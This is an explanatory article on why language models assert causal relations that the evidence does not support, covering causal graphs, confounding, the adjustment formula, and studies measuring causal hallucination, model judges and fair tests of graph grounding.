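# Why language models state causes that the evidence does not support, and whether a causal graph prevents it

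## What is an unsupported causal claim, and what is a causal graph?

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text a user gives it (the prompt). People use these models to summarise medical studies, comment on sales figures, trace faults in computer systems and explain decisions. These tasks all involve causal claims, which are statements that one thing brought about, raised, lowered or prevented another. For example, "The campaign lifted sales" is a causal claim. Many readers will also take "Sales were higher in the weeks of the campaign" for a causal claim, but it only describes when sales were higher.

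A causal claim is unsupported if the evidence given to the model does not back it. That evidence can be a document, a table or a causal graph. A causal graph is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. An unsupported claim can still be true. If a model sees only sales figures and writes that a campaign raised sales, it may be right, but the figures alone give a reader no reason to believe it. Researchers use a narrower term, causal hallucination, for a model's tendency to assert causal relations where there are none.

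One proposed remedy is grounding, or tying a model's output to supplied material such as documents, tables or a graph. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program finds relevant passages or parts of a graph and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. Parametric knowledge is instead stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes a distinction between intrinsic hallucinations, which are unsupported by the information supplied with the question, and extrinsic ones, which are unsupported by what the model should have encountered in training. A model asked why sales rise in December can answer from its weights without any table, and its answer will read much like one based on evidence.

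### Association and intervention

Two variables are associated if learning the value of one changes the probabilities for the other. Fever and influenza are associated, because anyone who learns that a patient has a fever should think influenza more likely. But lowering the fever with a pill does not cure the influenza, and a table of fevers and infections cannot show this, however large it is. *Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) explains that statistical analysis deals with probabilities while conditions stay the same, whereas a causal claim concerns what happens when somebody changes the conditions. Every causal conclusion drawn from observed data therefore rests on at least one causal assumption that those data cannot test.

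Causal notation distinguishes observing X from enforcing it. P(Y | X) is the probability of Y among the cases where X happens to occur. P(Y | do(X)) is the probability that Y would occur if someone enforced X across the whole population. The "do" marks an action, which ordinary probability theory has no symbol for.

The two numbers can differ because observing a value provides information that setting it does not. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains, observing a value also tells us something about its causes, and hence about the other effects of those causes. Setting the value overrides its usual causes, so it no longer carries this information. In a randomised trial, for example, a coin toss decides who takes the drug, so a patient's education or health insurance does not affect the decision as it normally would.

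### Nodes, edges and paths

A causal graph makes the untestable assumptions explicit. Its nodes are variables, its edges are arrows between them, and a path is a sequence of edges connecting one variable to another. One variable can affect another only along a path whose arrows all point from the first towards the second. If some arrows on a path point backwards, the variables at its ends may still vary together even if neither affects the other. Most of the theory deals with directed acyclic graphs (DAGs), in which following the arrows never leads back to the starting point.

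An arrow from X to Y means that X influences Y directly, through some process that no other variable in the graph mediates. Adding a variable that mediates this process makes the same influence indirect, so whether a cause is direct depends on the choice of variables in the graph.

The arrows that the author left out matter at least as much as those on the page. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, treat an arrow as a possible direct effect and a missing arrow as the assertion that there is no direct effect. Pearl makes the same point: an arrow leaves the strength of the influence open, to be settled from data, while a missing arrow sets it to zero. (This holds for a graph whose author meant it to be complete. In a graph that a program has compiled from articles, an arrow may be missing only because no article mentioned the relation.)

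Any graph with three or more variables is made up of three basic patterns, according to *A Survey on Causal Discovery Methods for I.I.D. and Time Series Data* (2023). In a chain (X → M → Y), X affects Y through a mediator, M. In a fork (X ← C → Y), C affects both X and Y. C is a confounder, a common cause that makes X and Y vary together even if neither affects the other. In a collider (X → E ← Y), X and Y both affect E.

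The patterns differ in what happens when an analyst holds the middle variable fixed by looking only at cases where it has the same value. In the chain and the fork, X and Y are associated at first, and the association disappears once the analyst fixes the middle variable. In the collider, X and Y are unrelated until the analyst fixes their common effect. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) calls this by its usual name, collider bias. Pearl illustrates it with two fair coins and a witness who reports that at least one of them shows tails. Before the report, knowing how one coin landed does not help predict the other. After the report it does, although neither coin affects the other. If the first coin shows heads, the second must show tails, and if the first shows tails, the second is equally likely to show heads or tails.

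The chains X → M → Y and X ← M ← Y and the fork X ← M → Y all imply that X and Y are associated and that the association disappears when M is held fixed. Even someone who knew the probabilities perfectly would need further assumptions or other information, such as the order of events in time, to tell them apart.

### An example: advertising and orders

In this hypothetical example, half of all weeks fall in a holiday season. A shop advertises in 80% of holiday weeks and 20% of ordinary weeks. Its orders are high in 70% of holiday weeks and 30% of ordinary weeks, whether or not it advertises. The graph is a fork, advertising ← season → orders, with no edge between advertising and orders. These rates give the following figures for 100 weeks.

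| | Holiday weeks with high orders | Ordinary weeks with high orders | All weeks with high orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop advertises | 28 of 40 | 3 of 10 | 31 of 50 (62%) |
| Shop does not advertise | 7 of 10 | 12 of 40 | 19 of 50 (38%) |

Anyone who sees only the last column finds a gap of 24 percentage points in favour of advertising. Within the holiday weeks the gap is zero (70% in both rows), and likewise within the ordinary weeks (30% in both rows). Advertised weeks do better because four fifths of them are holiday weeks:

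P(high orders | advertising) = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

P(high orders | no advertising) = 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.38

To find the effect of advertising, suppose that the shop advertises every week regardless of the season. In the graph, this removes the arrow from season to advertising and leaves the rest alone. The season keeps its normal frequency of one half:

P(high orders | do(advertising)) = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.50

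If the shop never advertises, the sum is the same, 0.50, and the effect is therefore zero. The two calculations use the same success rates, 0.7 and 0.3, and differ only in how they weight them. The association weights each kind of week by its share among the advertised weeks, the intervention by its share among all weeks. In general form, with C for the confounder, the second calculation is the adjustment formula:

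P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(C = c) × P(Y | X = x, C = c), summed over all values c.

Wang and colleagues use a less artificial example of the same problem, a job-training programme. People with more education or stronger motivation are more likely to enrol and also more likely to find work without the programme, so a simple comparison of participants and non-participants attributes the effects of education and motivation to the programme.

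The formula gives the right answer only if the season is the sole common cause, an assumption that comes from the graph and that the table cannot confirm. If the shop had not recorded the season, the 50% figure could not be calculated from the other two columns. For larger graphs, the do-calculus provides rules for rewriting expressions with "do" as expressions that can be estimated from data. *Supplement to Causal Models* (Hitchcock, 2018) reports that two teams independently proved in 2006 that these rules are complete, meaning that if they cannot express an effect in ordinary conditional probabilities, it cannot be done.

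### Kinds of unsupported claim

The causal graph has no arrow between advertising and orders in either direction, so a model that receives the last column of the table and writes that advertising raised orders has made up a causal link. Giving a figure, as in "advertising added 24 percentage points", looks more careful but makes the same error.

A reversed edge is a real causal relation that the model states backwards. Suppose that high orders empty the shop's shelves, but the model's commentary attributes the orders to the empty shelves. This may well sound plausible, since scarcity does sometimes attract customers.

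A model can also describe an indirect cause as direct. In the graph season → gift-buying → orders, the season affects orders only through gift-buying. The mistake hardly matters in a general summary, but it matters to a shop that wants to know what would happen if customers stopped buying gifts, because the season would then have no effect on orders in this graph.

*From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models make these mistakes when they have only the names or definitions of the variables. It took pairs of variables from six published graphs and asked 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) whether the first variable directly causes the second. The models wrongly answered yes in 36.0% of cases where the published arrow ran the other way, 40.0% where the first variable affected the second only through others,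 and 28.2% for all remaining pairs with no arrow between them. The models thus often recognise that two variables are causally related but get the direction wrong or mistake an indirect effect for a direct one. Most of the wrong answers, about 637,000 of some 712,000, still came from the remaining pairs, because most pairs in a sparse graph are of this kind. The largest graph, which has 186 variables, strongly influences the pooled rates, but the error rate was higher for indirect pairs than for the remaining pairs on all six graphs.

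A different error is to present a possible cause as the actual one. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Billy and Suzy each hold a rock, only Suzy throws, and a window breaks. The graph has an arrow from each child to the window because either throw would have broken it. Saying that Billy broke the window is therefore consistent with the graph's arrows, but it is false because he didn't throw. Identifying the actual cause requires knowing what happened in the particular case, as well as the graph.

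Even then, percentages may not show whether the holidays caused high orders in a particular week. Suppose the shop had high orders in 70 of 100 holiday weeks, and would have had them in 30 of those 100 weeks without the holidays. If those 30 weeks are all among the 70, the holidays caused the high orders in the other 40, or 57% of the 70. If they are instead the 30 weeks in which holiday orders stayed low, the holidays caused the high orders in all 70. The data fit both cases, so the table supports "the holidays raise orders" but not the stronger claim "orders were high last week because of the holidays".

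Root cause analysis, which means finding the original fault behind the symptoms of a failing system, is a search for actual causes. Many faults can slow down a website, and the engineer wants to find the one that did. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), which examines language models at this task in cloud computing, separates two easily confused errors. "Fabricated evidence" means that the model reports an alert or a log entry that is not in the material. "Spurious causal attribution" means that it asserts a causal relation that neither the alerts nor the supplied graph supports, though every alert in the explanation may be real.

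Finally, a model can state a tentative finding as certain. For example, an analyst writes that advertising "may have contributed" to orders, and the model writes in its summary that advertising "drove" them. *Causal Language in Observational Studies* (2025) classifies sentences by their wording, treating "increase" or "lead to" as causal, "may" or "appear to" as conditional, and "associated with" as correlational. By this standard, 31.0% of 81,132 conclusions from research abstracts contained a causal claim. Some of the overstatement may therefore already be in the source, and a model can repeat a source accurately and still make a claim that the study did not justify.

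### What the explanation is about

Whether a causal statement is correct depends on what it is meant to explain. In the example above, "Orders were high because of the advertising" is false as an explanation of the actual orders. But it may be a correct answer to the question of what reason the manager gave in a memo, if the manager named the advertising there.

Suppose the shop also has a forecasting program whose only input is whether an advertisement will run. The program is right to forecast a 62% probability of high orders for advertised weeks and 38% for other weeks. "The forecast is high because of the advertising" is a true statement about the program, and anyone can check it by changing the input and running the program again. A reader who takes it as a statement about customers will waste money on advertising. Models asked to put another program's prediction into words can switch,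 within a single clause, from a claim about the program to a claim about what it predicts.

Self-explanation, a model's account of why it gave its own answer, is different because it concerns a computation inside the model. *Exploring the Reliability of Self-explanation and its Relationship with Classification* (2025) studied language models that classify financial cases and explain their decisions. It counted factual errors separately from causal errors, such as citing a negative attribute as a reason for a positive classification, and found that causal errors were more common. Readers can spot this kind of contradiction in the text. However, an explanation without contradictions can still name a reason that played no part in producing the answer, and readers cannot detect this from the text alone.

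### Graph agreement and causal correctness

A claim has graph agreement if it matches the supplied graph, and causal correctness if it is true of the world. Research on summarising and translation has long used a similar distinction. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) defines an output as faithful if it is consistent with its source and factual if it corresponds to real-world knowledge. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives an example of an answer that is factual but not faithful. The supplied text puts the founding of Google in 2001, and the model answers 1998. The answer is true, but it counts as an error because the task was to follow the text.

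A claim can likewise agree with a causal graph and still be false. Suppose the season accounts for both advertising and orders, but the shop's manager believes that advertising raises orders and draws an arrow from one to the other. If a model receives this graph and writes that advertising raises orders, its claim matches the graph but is false. If the model writes instead that the season accounts for both, the claim is true, but a program that compares claims with edges will mark it as a mistake. This comparison is easy because the program only has to look up whether an edge or path exists. Establishing that a causal claim is correct takes an experiment, or data together with the kind of assumptions that Pearl's rule requires.

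The difference also affects how to read error rates such as those of Kumar and colleagues. Each of their six subject areas has a single reference graph, which may lack some arrows because of modelling choices, such as how finely to divide a process into steps. The researchers therefore caution that not every answer they scored as a false edge is causally invalid.

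## How are unsupported causal claims counted, and how common are they?

To count the unsupported causal claims in a text, a researcher needs something to check the text's claims against, such as a causal graph. The researcher extracts every causal claim and matches its cause and effect to variables in the graph. The researcher then looks for an edge from the cause to the effect, or a path of arrows that all point toward the effect, and labels the claim according to what the graph contains.

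Suppose the shop's full graph has the arrows season → advertising, season → gift-buying → orders, and orders → empty shelves. A model receives the December figures and writes five sentences about them.

| Sentence | As variables | In the graph | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The holidays brought in gift buyers. | season → gift-buying | an edge | supported |
| The holidays raised orders. | season → orders | a path through gift-buying | supported (indirect) |
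| Advertising raised orders. | advertising → orders | no forward path | unsupported (invented) |
| Empty shelves attracted customers. | empty shelves → orders | an edge the other way | unsupported (reversed) |
| Orders were higher in advertised weeks. | none | not applicable | not a causal claim |

Two of the four causal claims are unsupported, so the rate is 50%. A stricter counter who accepts only direct edges would also reject the second sentence and report 75%. The matching step also requires judgement. "Marketing" probably means advertising, but "the December offers" might mean a discount, for which the graph has no variable. The graph neither supports nor contradicts such a claim, so a careful count lists it separately.

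The reported rate also depends on the denominator. A researcher can report the share of claims that are unsupported or the share of explanations that contain at least one such claim, and the second figure rises with the length of the explanations. Many studies avoid extraction, matching and the choice of denominator by giving the model a pair of variables or events and asking whether one causes the other. Kumar and colleagues' error rates of 28% to 40% come from a test of this kind. Such a test cannot measure how often a model states a false cause that nobody has suggested.

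### Judging pairs of events

The first large test of this kind on chat models came from Gao, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Is ChatGPT a Good Causal Reasoner?* They gave four OpenAI models a sentence, picked out two events in it and asked whether there was a causal relationship between them. In one sentence, a woman whose employer had suspended her from a factory job returned with a gun and injured a co-worker. The correct answer for "suspended" and "injuring" is yes. The reference was a set of labels that came with three published collections of annotated texts. The strongest of the four models, GPT-4, produced these results on samples of 1,000 pairs from each collection:

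| Collection | Causal pairs judged correctly | Non-causal pairs judged correctly | Share of "yes" answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| EventStoryLine | 94.7% | 41.4% | 27.2% |
| Causal-TimeBank | 97.4% | 39.1% | 6.1% |
| MAVEN-ERE | 92.4% | 33.9% | 22.5% |

GPT-4 identified nearly all the causal relations, but it also labeled about six in ten of the unrelated event pairs as causal. Gao and colleagues called this tendency causal hallucination, an early use of the term. They suspected that it came partly from training text, because writers seldom mention that two events are unrelated.

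The last column, precision, depends heavily on how common causal pairs are. GPT-4's accuracy was similar on EventStoryLine and Causal-TimeBank, yet its precision was more than four times as high on EventStoryLine. Causal pairs make up about 18% of EventStoryLine but only about 4% of Causal-TimeBank, so the same tendency to label pairs as causal produces many more false claims for each true one in Causal-TimeBank. A precision figure from one collection therefore does not apply to another.

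The form of the question had an even larger effect. On COPA, a set of everyday cause-and-effect questions, GPT-4 chose the better of two candidate causes or effects 98.1% of the time. When Gao and colleagues split each question into two yes-or-no questions, one for each candidate, GPT-4 still accepted 97.9% of the true candidates but rejected only 38.5% of the false ones. A multiple-choice test only requires the model to rank two candidates, so a model can score well on it and still accept most false candidates.

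### The causal hallucination rate

The gap between the two accuracies can serve as a measure in its own right. Zhao and Yan (2026), in *Generating Effective CoT Traces for Mitigating Causal Hallucination*, call it the causal hallucination rate (CHR):

CHR = accuracy on causal pairs − accuracy on non-causal pairs

A model that judges 92% of causal pairs and 40% of non-causal pairs correctly has a rate of 52 percentage points. Always answering yes gives a rate of 100, and always answering no gives −100. Flipping a coin gets 50% of each kind of pair right, so its rate is zero even though its answers are useless.

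The measure thus shows which way a model is biased, but it doesn't measure how well the model tells the two kinds of pair apart. A model with accuracies of 95% and 80% has a rate of 15 points, while a model with 60% on both kinds has a rate of zero, even though the first model is more accurate on both.

For this reason the rate needs a second number beside it. Zhao and Yan report mean accuracy, the average of the two accuracies, which is 50% for the coin. A reader can recover the original figures from the pair of numbers:

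accuracy on causal pairs = mean accuracy + CHR / 2

accuracy on non-causal pairs = mean accuracy − CHR / 2

For their main result, Zhao and Yan trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on worked examples of reasoning about event pairs from EventStoryLine. Its causal hallucination rate fell from 83.54 to 6.26 points, and its mean accuracy rose from 52.97% to 66.00%. Applying the formulas to these figures shows that its accuracy on non-causal pairs rose from 11.2% to 62.9%, while its accuracy on causal pairs fell from 94.7% to 69.1%. The training clearly helped, but the model still asserts a causal relation for 37% of non-causal pairs, despite a hallucination rate of only 6 points, and it now misses 31% of the real relations instead of 5%.

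Their table gives GPT-4 a rate of 53.30, exactly the gap between its accuracy on causal pairs (94.7%) and on non-causal pairs (41.4%) in Gao and colleagues' EventStoryLine figures. The table also gives a mean accuracy of 51.40%, which looks like a mistake, because the mean of those two accuracies is 68%. The 51.40% matches GPT-4's accuracy over all pairs, most of which are non-causal.

*Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, a survey by Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026), reports the opposite error in Qwen models, which often decline to infer a causal relation even where the text contains enough evidence for one. It calls this error causal neglect and suggests that instruction training may have made the models' answers more conservative. However, Zhao and Yan measured a rate of plus 60 points for one Qwen model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. The direction of the error probably depends on the version and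 the prompt as well as the model family, and a result for one model is weak evidence about another.

### Data that show no effect

Other studies test what a model concludes from data, rather than how it reads a sentence about a pair of events. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, adapted a classic psychological experiment called the contingency judgment task. They wrote 1,000 medical scenarios, each listing 20 to 100 patients. Recovery was equally common with and without the treatment, so the data gave no reason to believe that the treatment worked. The model, in the role of a doctor or medical researcher, had to rate the treatment's effectiveness from 0 to 100, and the correct answer was always 0.

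GPT-4o-mini gave an average rating of 75.7 and never answered 0. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 40.5, with 4.6% zeros, and Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 33.1, with 20.5% zeros. Some scenarios used real drugs, such as paracetamol for fever, for which a high rating is correct in reality even though the list of patients does not support it. But the ratings were no lower for invented medicines and diseases, which the models could not have learned about in training.

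The size of these ratings is harder to interpret. The instructions described 50 as "quite effective", so a model that chose the midpoint to express uncertainty would appear to make a strong claim. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that models may avoid the ends of a scale. The study included no scenarios in which the treatment helped or harmed, so its results cannot show whether the ratings would have risen or fallen with the evidence.

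*Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a broader test of statistical judgement, the CausalPitfalls benchmark. (Ice cream sales and drownings rise together because hot weather increases both.) The benchmark has 75 questions and 75 datasets, each with more than 500 cases. Du and colleagues simulated the data from their own causal graphs, so they know the true effects. In one dataset, a drug harms both young and old patients but appears to help patients overall, because age affects both who takes the drug and who recovers. A model earns full marks if it identifies age as a confounder, compares patients within each age group and states that the overall figure is misleading.

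The ten models either answered directly from the raw data or wrote a program to analyse it and then interpreted the output. The best, OpenAI's o4-mini, earned 40.7% of the available marks when answering directly and 43.0% with code. Code helped GPT-4.1 more, raising its score from 25.2% to 37.3%, but the small model Mistral-7B fell from 14.4% to 7.7% because many of its programs failed.

Hints in the question affected scores more than the use of code did. The easiest version of a question names the confounder and includes an instruction to adjust for it. The hardest includes only the question of whether the treatment affects the outcome, which is closest to what a user without statistical training would type. When answering directly, o4-mini scored 60.7% on the easiest versions and 17.8% on the hardest.

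A model can lose marks on these scores for leaving out a confidence interval, so a score of 40% does not mean that 60% of its causal statements were wrong. Two smaller experiments by Du and colleagues in the same work come closer to measuring unsupported claims. In the first, they simulated data on a drink and changed only its brand name. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash called the drink beneficial when it was named "HealthPlus" and harmful when it was named "UltraSugar", whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called it beneficial in all four combinations of name and true effect. In the second, the models were given real success rates of men and women applying for research funding in the Netherlands. All of them reported either gender bias or a paradox caused by the mix of disciplines, although a careful analysis supports neither.

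### Invented causes of real incidents

In the studies so far, the researchers built the data or chose the pairs. In *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can find the causes of real events, using 950 public reports on failures at Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. They removed the sentences that gave away the cause and asked models to name it from the title and a summary of the rest. They compared the answers with the cause that the company's own engineers had published.

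The researchers checked 375 of these answers by hand, which GPT-4.1 and two open-weight models had given for 125 incidents. Of these, 99 (26.4%) named the right cause, and 7 of those matched the engineers' account precisely. Of the 276 wrong answers, 84 contained invented facts, 73 used faulty reasoning and 103 fitted no category. In the remaining 16, the model declined to name a cause.

The count of 84 understates the number of unsupported claims, since a cause reached through faulty reasoning is also unsupported. Some of the 99 correct answers may have been lucky guesses, because a description of symptoms often fits several causes. However, the task encouraged guessing by asking for a cause, as an engineer does when asking a model the same question during an outage. The models declined to answer in only about 4% of cases.

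Automatic scoring can also give wrong causes high marks. In one incident, Google customers could not attach files to support requests because of a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers. The model attributed the failure to a "backend service, API, or database". Its answer still scored high on the usual automatic measures, which compare wording or meaning with the reference text. Tran and colleagues explain that descriptions of root causes often have the form "A happened due to B", and a model can copy A from the summary and invent B. Any study that relies on text similarity alone will therefore miss many fabricated causes. This also limits what CloudIR-Bench shows about GPT-5.2, the newest model in it, because the hand check did not include that model.

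### Newer models

The older rates describe models that newer ones have replaced. Gao and colleagues tested models from 2022 and 2023, and the contingency study, CausalPitfalls and the hand check in CloudIR-Bench tested models from 2025 or earlier. None of these figures is a sound estimate for a leading model of 2026. None of the newer studies below repeats the event-pair test, so the difference between the old and new rates is not a reliable measure of progress.

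*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people, which the contingency study did not do. Nine models and 100 people read stories and rated how strongly two events were connected, from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning "uncertain". In one story, the events were a surge in emails and a decision about a promotion. In the other, they were visits by some business owners and a rise in prices. Neither story contained decisive evidence of a connection. The average rating was 4.34 for people, 5.54 for GPT-5 and 6.24 for GPT-5.2.

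GPT-5.2's rating fell to 2.55 when Mai and colleagues changed the order of events so that the supposed cause came too late, and rose to 6.98 when they added direct evidence of a connection. GPT-5.2 responds to evidence, but it rates a suggestive coincidence almost as high as a proven connection. The study used only two stories, so the exact size of the gap between models and people is uncertain.

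*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) provides the clearest results for models released in 2026. Okumura wrote six scenarios in which a company's use of AI was correlated with some outcome but the evidence could not establish a cause. Four models (GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of Claude, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6) each answered 60 prompts that asked for academic scrutiny of the correlation and 60 that asked for practical advice. Okumura counted an answer as cautious if it withheld causal judgement and explained why, for instance by naming a possible confounder.

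Between 91.7% and 100% of each model's academic answers were cautious, but only 6.7% to 18.3% of its practical answers were. The 200 practical prompts that asked for a recommendation or a rationale produced only one cautious answer, so nearly all the cautious practical answers came from the other 40 prompts. When Okumura asked the models to reconsider their practical answers in terms of causal relationships, the new answers were cautious in 71.4% to 100% of cases.

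These percentages measure how often answers lacked a warning, and an answer without a warning does not necessarily contain a false causal claim. Still, recommending wider use of AI because it is correlated with better results means assuming that the AI produced those results. The scenarios cover a single business topic, but the same model can do very well or very badly depending on the prompt, so one overall error rate for these models would mean little.

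*HalluWorld* (2026) is a benchmark that compares a model's claims with a simulated world whose state the researchers know, and its results vary just as widely. On one group of causal tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 made no false claims, while OpenAI's older o3 had an error rate of 43.3%. On another task, which involves escaping flood and fire while hearing misleading testimony, Sonnet 4.6 had an error rate of 56.1%.

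### Coverage

A model can reduce its unsupported claims by making fewer claims of any kind. A count of errors therefore needs to be paired with coverage, the share of the relevant true causal relations that an explanation mentions.

Suppose a reference graph contains eight relations that matter for a question. Without the graph, a model makes ten causal claims, of which six match different relations in the graph and four are unsupported. With the graph in its prompt, the model makes five claims, of which four match and one is unsupported.

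| | Without the graph | With the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 10 | 5 |
| Unsupported claims | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| Coverage | 6 of 8 (75%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |

The headline result would be that the graph cut the rate of unsupported claims in half. But the reader of the second explanation also learns of two fewer real causes. A common way to combine the two considerations is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (here the share of claims that are supported) and coverage:

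without the graph: 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67

with the graph: 2 × 0.80 × 0.50 / (0.80 + 0.50) = 0.62

By this measure the graph made the explanation slightly worse. But it did more than shorten the text. Deleting five of the original ten claims at random would leave, on average, three supported claims and two unsupported ones, compared with four and one here. Whether having three fewer unsupported claims is worth having two fewer supported ones depends on the use. An engineer who can quickly test each suspected fault may prefer the longer list, while a patient reading about a treatment may be better off with the shorter one.

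*SERE* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case of this trade-off. Its method adds two solved examples to the prompt, one causal and one non-causal, chosen for their structural similarity to the case at hand. On EventStoryLine, this raised GPT-4o-mini's precision from 28.4% to 48.3% but lowered its recall, the share of true causal pairs that the model identifies, from 82.9% to 51.5%. Recall is the equivalent of coverage in a test of pairs. For every 100 true relations, the model found 83 and added about 209 false ones without the examples, compared with 52 found and about 55 false ones added with them. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 42.3% to 49.9%, so the more cautious version scores better on this combined measure even though it misses almost half of the true relations.

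### Models as judges

Checking thousands of explanations by hand is expensive, so researchers often have a language model grade them. CausalPitfalls used GPT-4o. Three doctoral students in statistics also graded 150 of the answers, and their marks differed from GPT-4o's by an average of 11% of the maximum score. Du and colleagues regard this as close agreement, but the difference is sizable compared with the models' overall scores, which ranged from about 8% to 43%. Errors in both directions would partly cancel out in those averages, however.

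More specifically, the judge may grade by its own beliefs instead of the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 model judges on factual questions. Each judge saw a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and had to decide whether the candidate agreed with the reference. The researchers then replaced the reference with a false answer, such as the name of a different person. The task stayed the same, so the judge should have accepted a candidate that matched the new reference and rejected one that matched the old.

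On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the reference answers were replaced with randomly chosen false ones. Half of the candidates matched the reference, so rejecting everything would have scored 50%. The judges' most common failure was to reject a candidate that agreed with the false reference. The drop almost disappeared when the replacement agreed with the judge's parametric knowledge, which suggests that conflict with that knowledge caused the problem. Detailed instructions, examples and requests to reason step by step did not solve it.

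Newer judges did much better. GPT-5's accuracy on the same questions fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Accuracy fell from 99.0% to 85.2% for a version of Qwen-3-30B that reasons before answering, and from 98.6% to 49.3% for the version that does not.

The same error would distort a count of causal claims, which Lee and colleagues did not test. A model judge that has learned that advertising raises sales may mark "advertising raised orders" as supported even though the shop's graph has no such arrow. If the model under test makes the claim for the same reason, the count misses it. It is safer to use a model only to extract the claims and match them to variables, and then have an ordinary program look up the edge or path. The matching can still go wrong, so people should check a sample of it. Researchers who use a model judge can adapt Lee and colleagues' test by giving the judge a graph with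 some arrows reversed and checking whether its verdicts change accordingly.

### A fair test of grounding

If a model makes fewer unsupported claims when its prompt includes a causal graph, the graph may have helped because it contains information the model lacked, because arrows are easier to follow than prose, or because any list of variables keeps the model on the subject. Comparing prompts with and without the graph cannot separate these explanations. A fair test needs several versions of the prompt, all used with the same model and questions.

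| What the prompt contains | What the comparison reveals |
|---|---|
| No causal information | The starting rate |
| The facts as prose | Whether the information helps |
| The same facts as a graph | Whether the graph format adds anything to the prose |
| The graph with its edges shuffled | Whether the model uses the arrows or only the names |
| The true graph plus one false edge | Whether the model repeats an error in the graph |

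The prose and the graph must carry the same facts, including the absence of direct effects, which a complete graph shows by leaving out arrows. If the prose lists only the effects that exist, the graph contains more information, and any advantage it has may come entirely from that information rather than from its format. Adding a sentence to the prose that says there are no other direct effects removes the difference.

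The shuffled graph has the same variables and number of arrows as the true graph but connects the variables wrongly. The researcher checks the resulting claims against both graphs. If the rate of unsupported claims, measured against the true graph, is as low as it was with the correct arrows, the model did not need the arrows, and a list of variable names might have worked equally well. If the claims instead match the shuffled graph, the model is following whatever graph it receives, so its claims can agree with that graph and still be causally wrong.

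The planted edge is a milder test of this, and closer to what happens in practice, because the graph contains only one mistake. Suppose the researcher adds an arrow from advertising to orders. The model might have made this claim anyway, so the relevant figure is the increase in how often the claim appears. If it appears in 30% of explanations with the true graph and in 80% with the planted edge, the edge accounts for 50 percentage points. A separate run with an implausible edge, such as one from empty shelves to the season, is also useful, because a model may reject an arrow that contradicts its parametric knowledge but accept one that sounds reasonable.

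In every version, the researcher should report coverage and the number of claims along with the rate of unsupported ones, and whoever grades the explanations should not know which prompt produced them. Okumura's results suggest also running the whole test both with requests for analysis and with requests for advice.

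## Why do language models supply causes that the evidence does not show?

Researchers have traced unsupported causal claims to the text that models learn from, the order in which that text mentions events, the rewards used in later training and the wording of the user's question. Several of these may operate at once. Researchers have tested some of these explanations by changing the suspected cause and measuring the effect on the model's answers. These experiments show that a model can learn to treat sequence as causation, that training on human preferences can lead a model to infer causes almost everywhere, and that the wording of a question strongly affects the answer. Three other explanations have weaker support, from correlations or argument: that writers seldom record the absence of a cause, that models repeat memorized causal sentences, and that test scoring encourages guessing.

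### Reporting bias

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word of existing text. That text states many causes but few non-causes. Newspapers report that a storm caused a power cut, but hardly ever list the things it did not affect. Phrases such as "led to" and "therefore" mark causal relations, but nothing comparable marks the far more numerous pairs of unrelated events. Gao and colleagues suspected that this reporting bias led to GPT-4's false "yes" answers, but they did not test it.

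One of their comparisons suggests that the mix of training examples can affect which way a model is biased. BERT, a much smaller model, learned the task from labelled EventStoryLine pairs, most of them non-causal. It judged 83.6% of non-causal pairs correctly but only 59.5% of causal ones, whereas GPT-4 did better on the causal pairs.

Other results fit this explanation less well. On e-CARE, a collection of cause-and-effect questions from many fields, OpenAI's older text-davinci-002 accepted only 18.5% of the true pairs. It had also learned from ordinary text, so a shortage of stated non-causes does not always make a model say yes. Adding non-causal examples to the prompt did not reliably help. With one causal and four non-causal examples, text-davinci-003's accuracy on non-causal EventStoryLine pairs fell from 67.7% to 27.1%. With four causal and 48 non-causal examples, its accuracy rose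 to 77.0%.

A direct test would be to add statements that one thing did not cause another to the training text, then count how many causes the model invents. An experiment on the order of events, described below, comes close.

### Recitation

A person can learn that altitude affects temperature by taking measurements on mountains or by reading an encyclopedia. A language model can learn it only from text. In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argue that learning from text explains how models can answer causal questions at all. Ordinary observations cannot settle what an intervention would do, but sentences about interventions are also data, and a model can learn which of them go with which questions. The researchers call a causal model "meta" if its observational data can be used to answer questions about interventions in another causal model. For example, an encyclopedia's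 text is observational data for a language model, but it contains causal facts about mountains.

They conjecture that a model gives a right causal answer only when the fact appeared in its training data and repeating it reduced the training error. The same process would produce unsupported claims, because training text also contains false causal statements, and a true general statement may not apply to a particular case. For example, a model trained on many statements that advertising raises sales can repeat the claim about a shop whose figures show no such effect.

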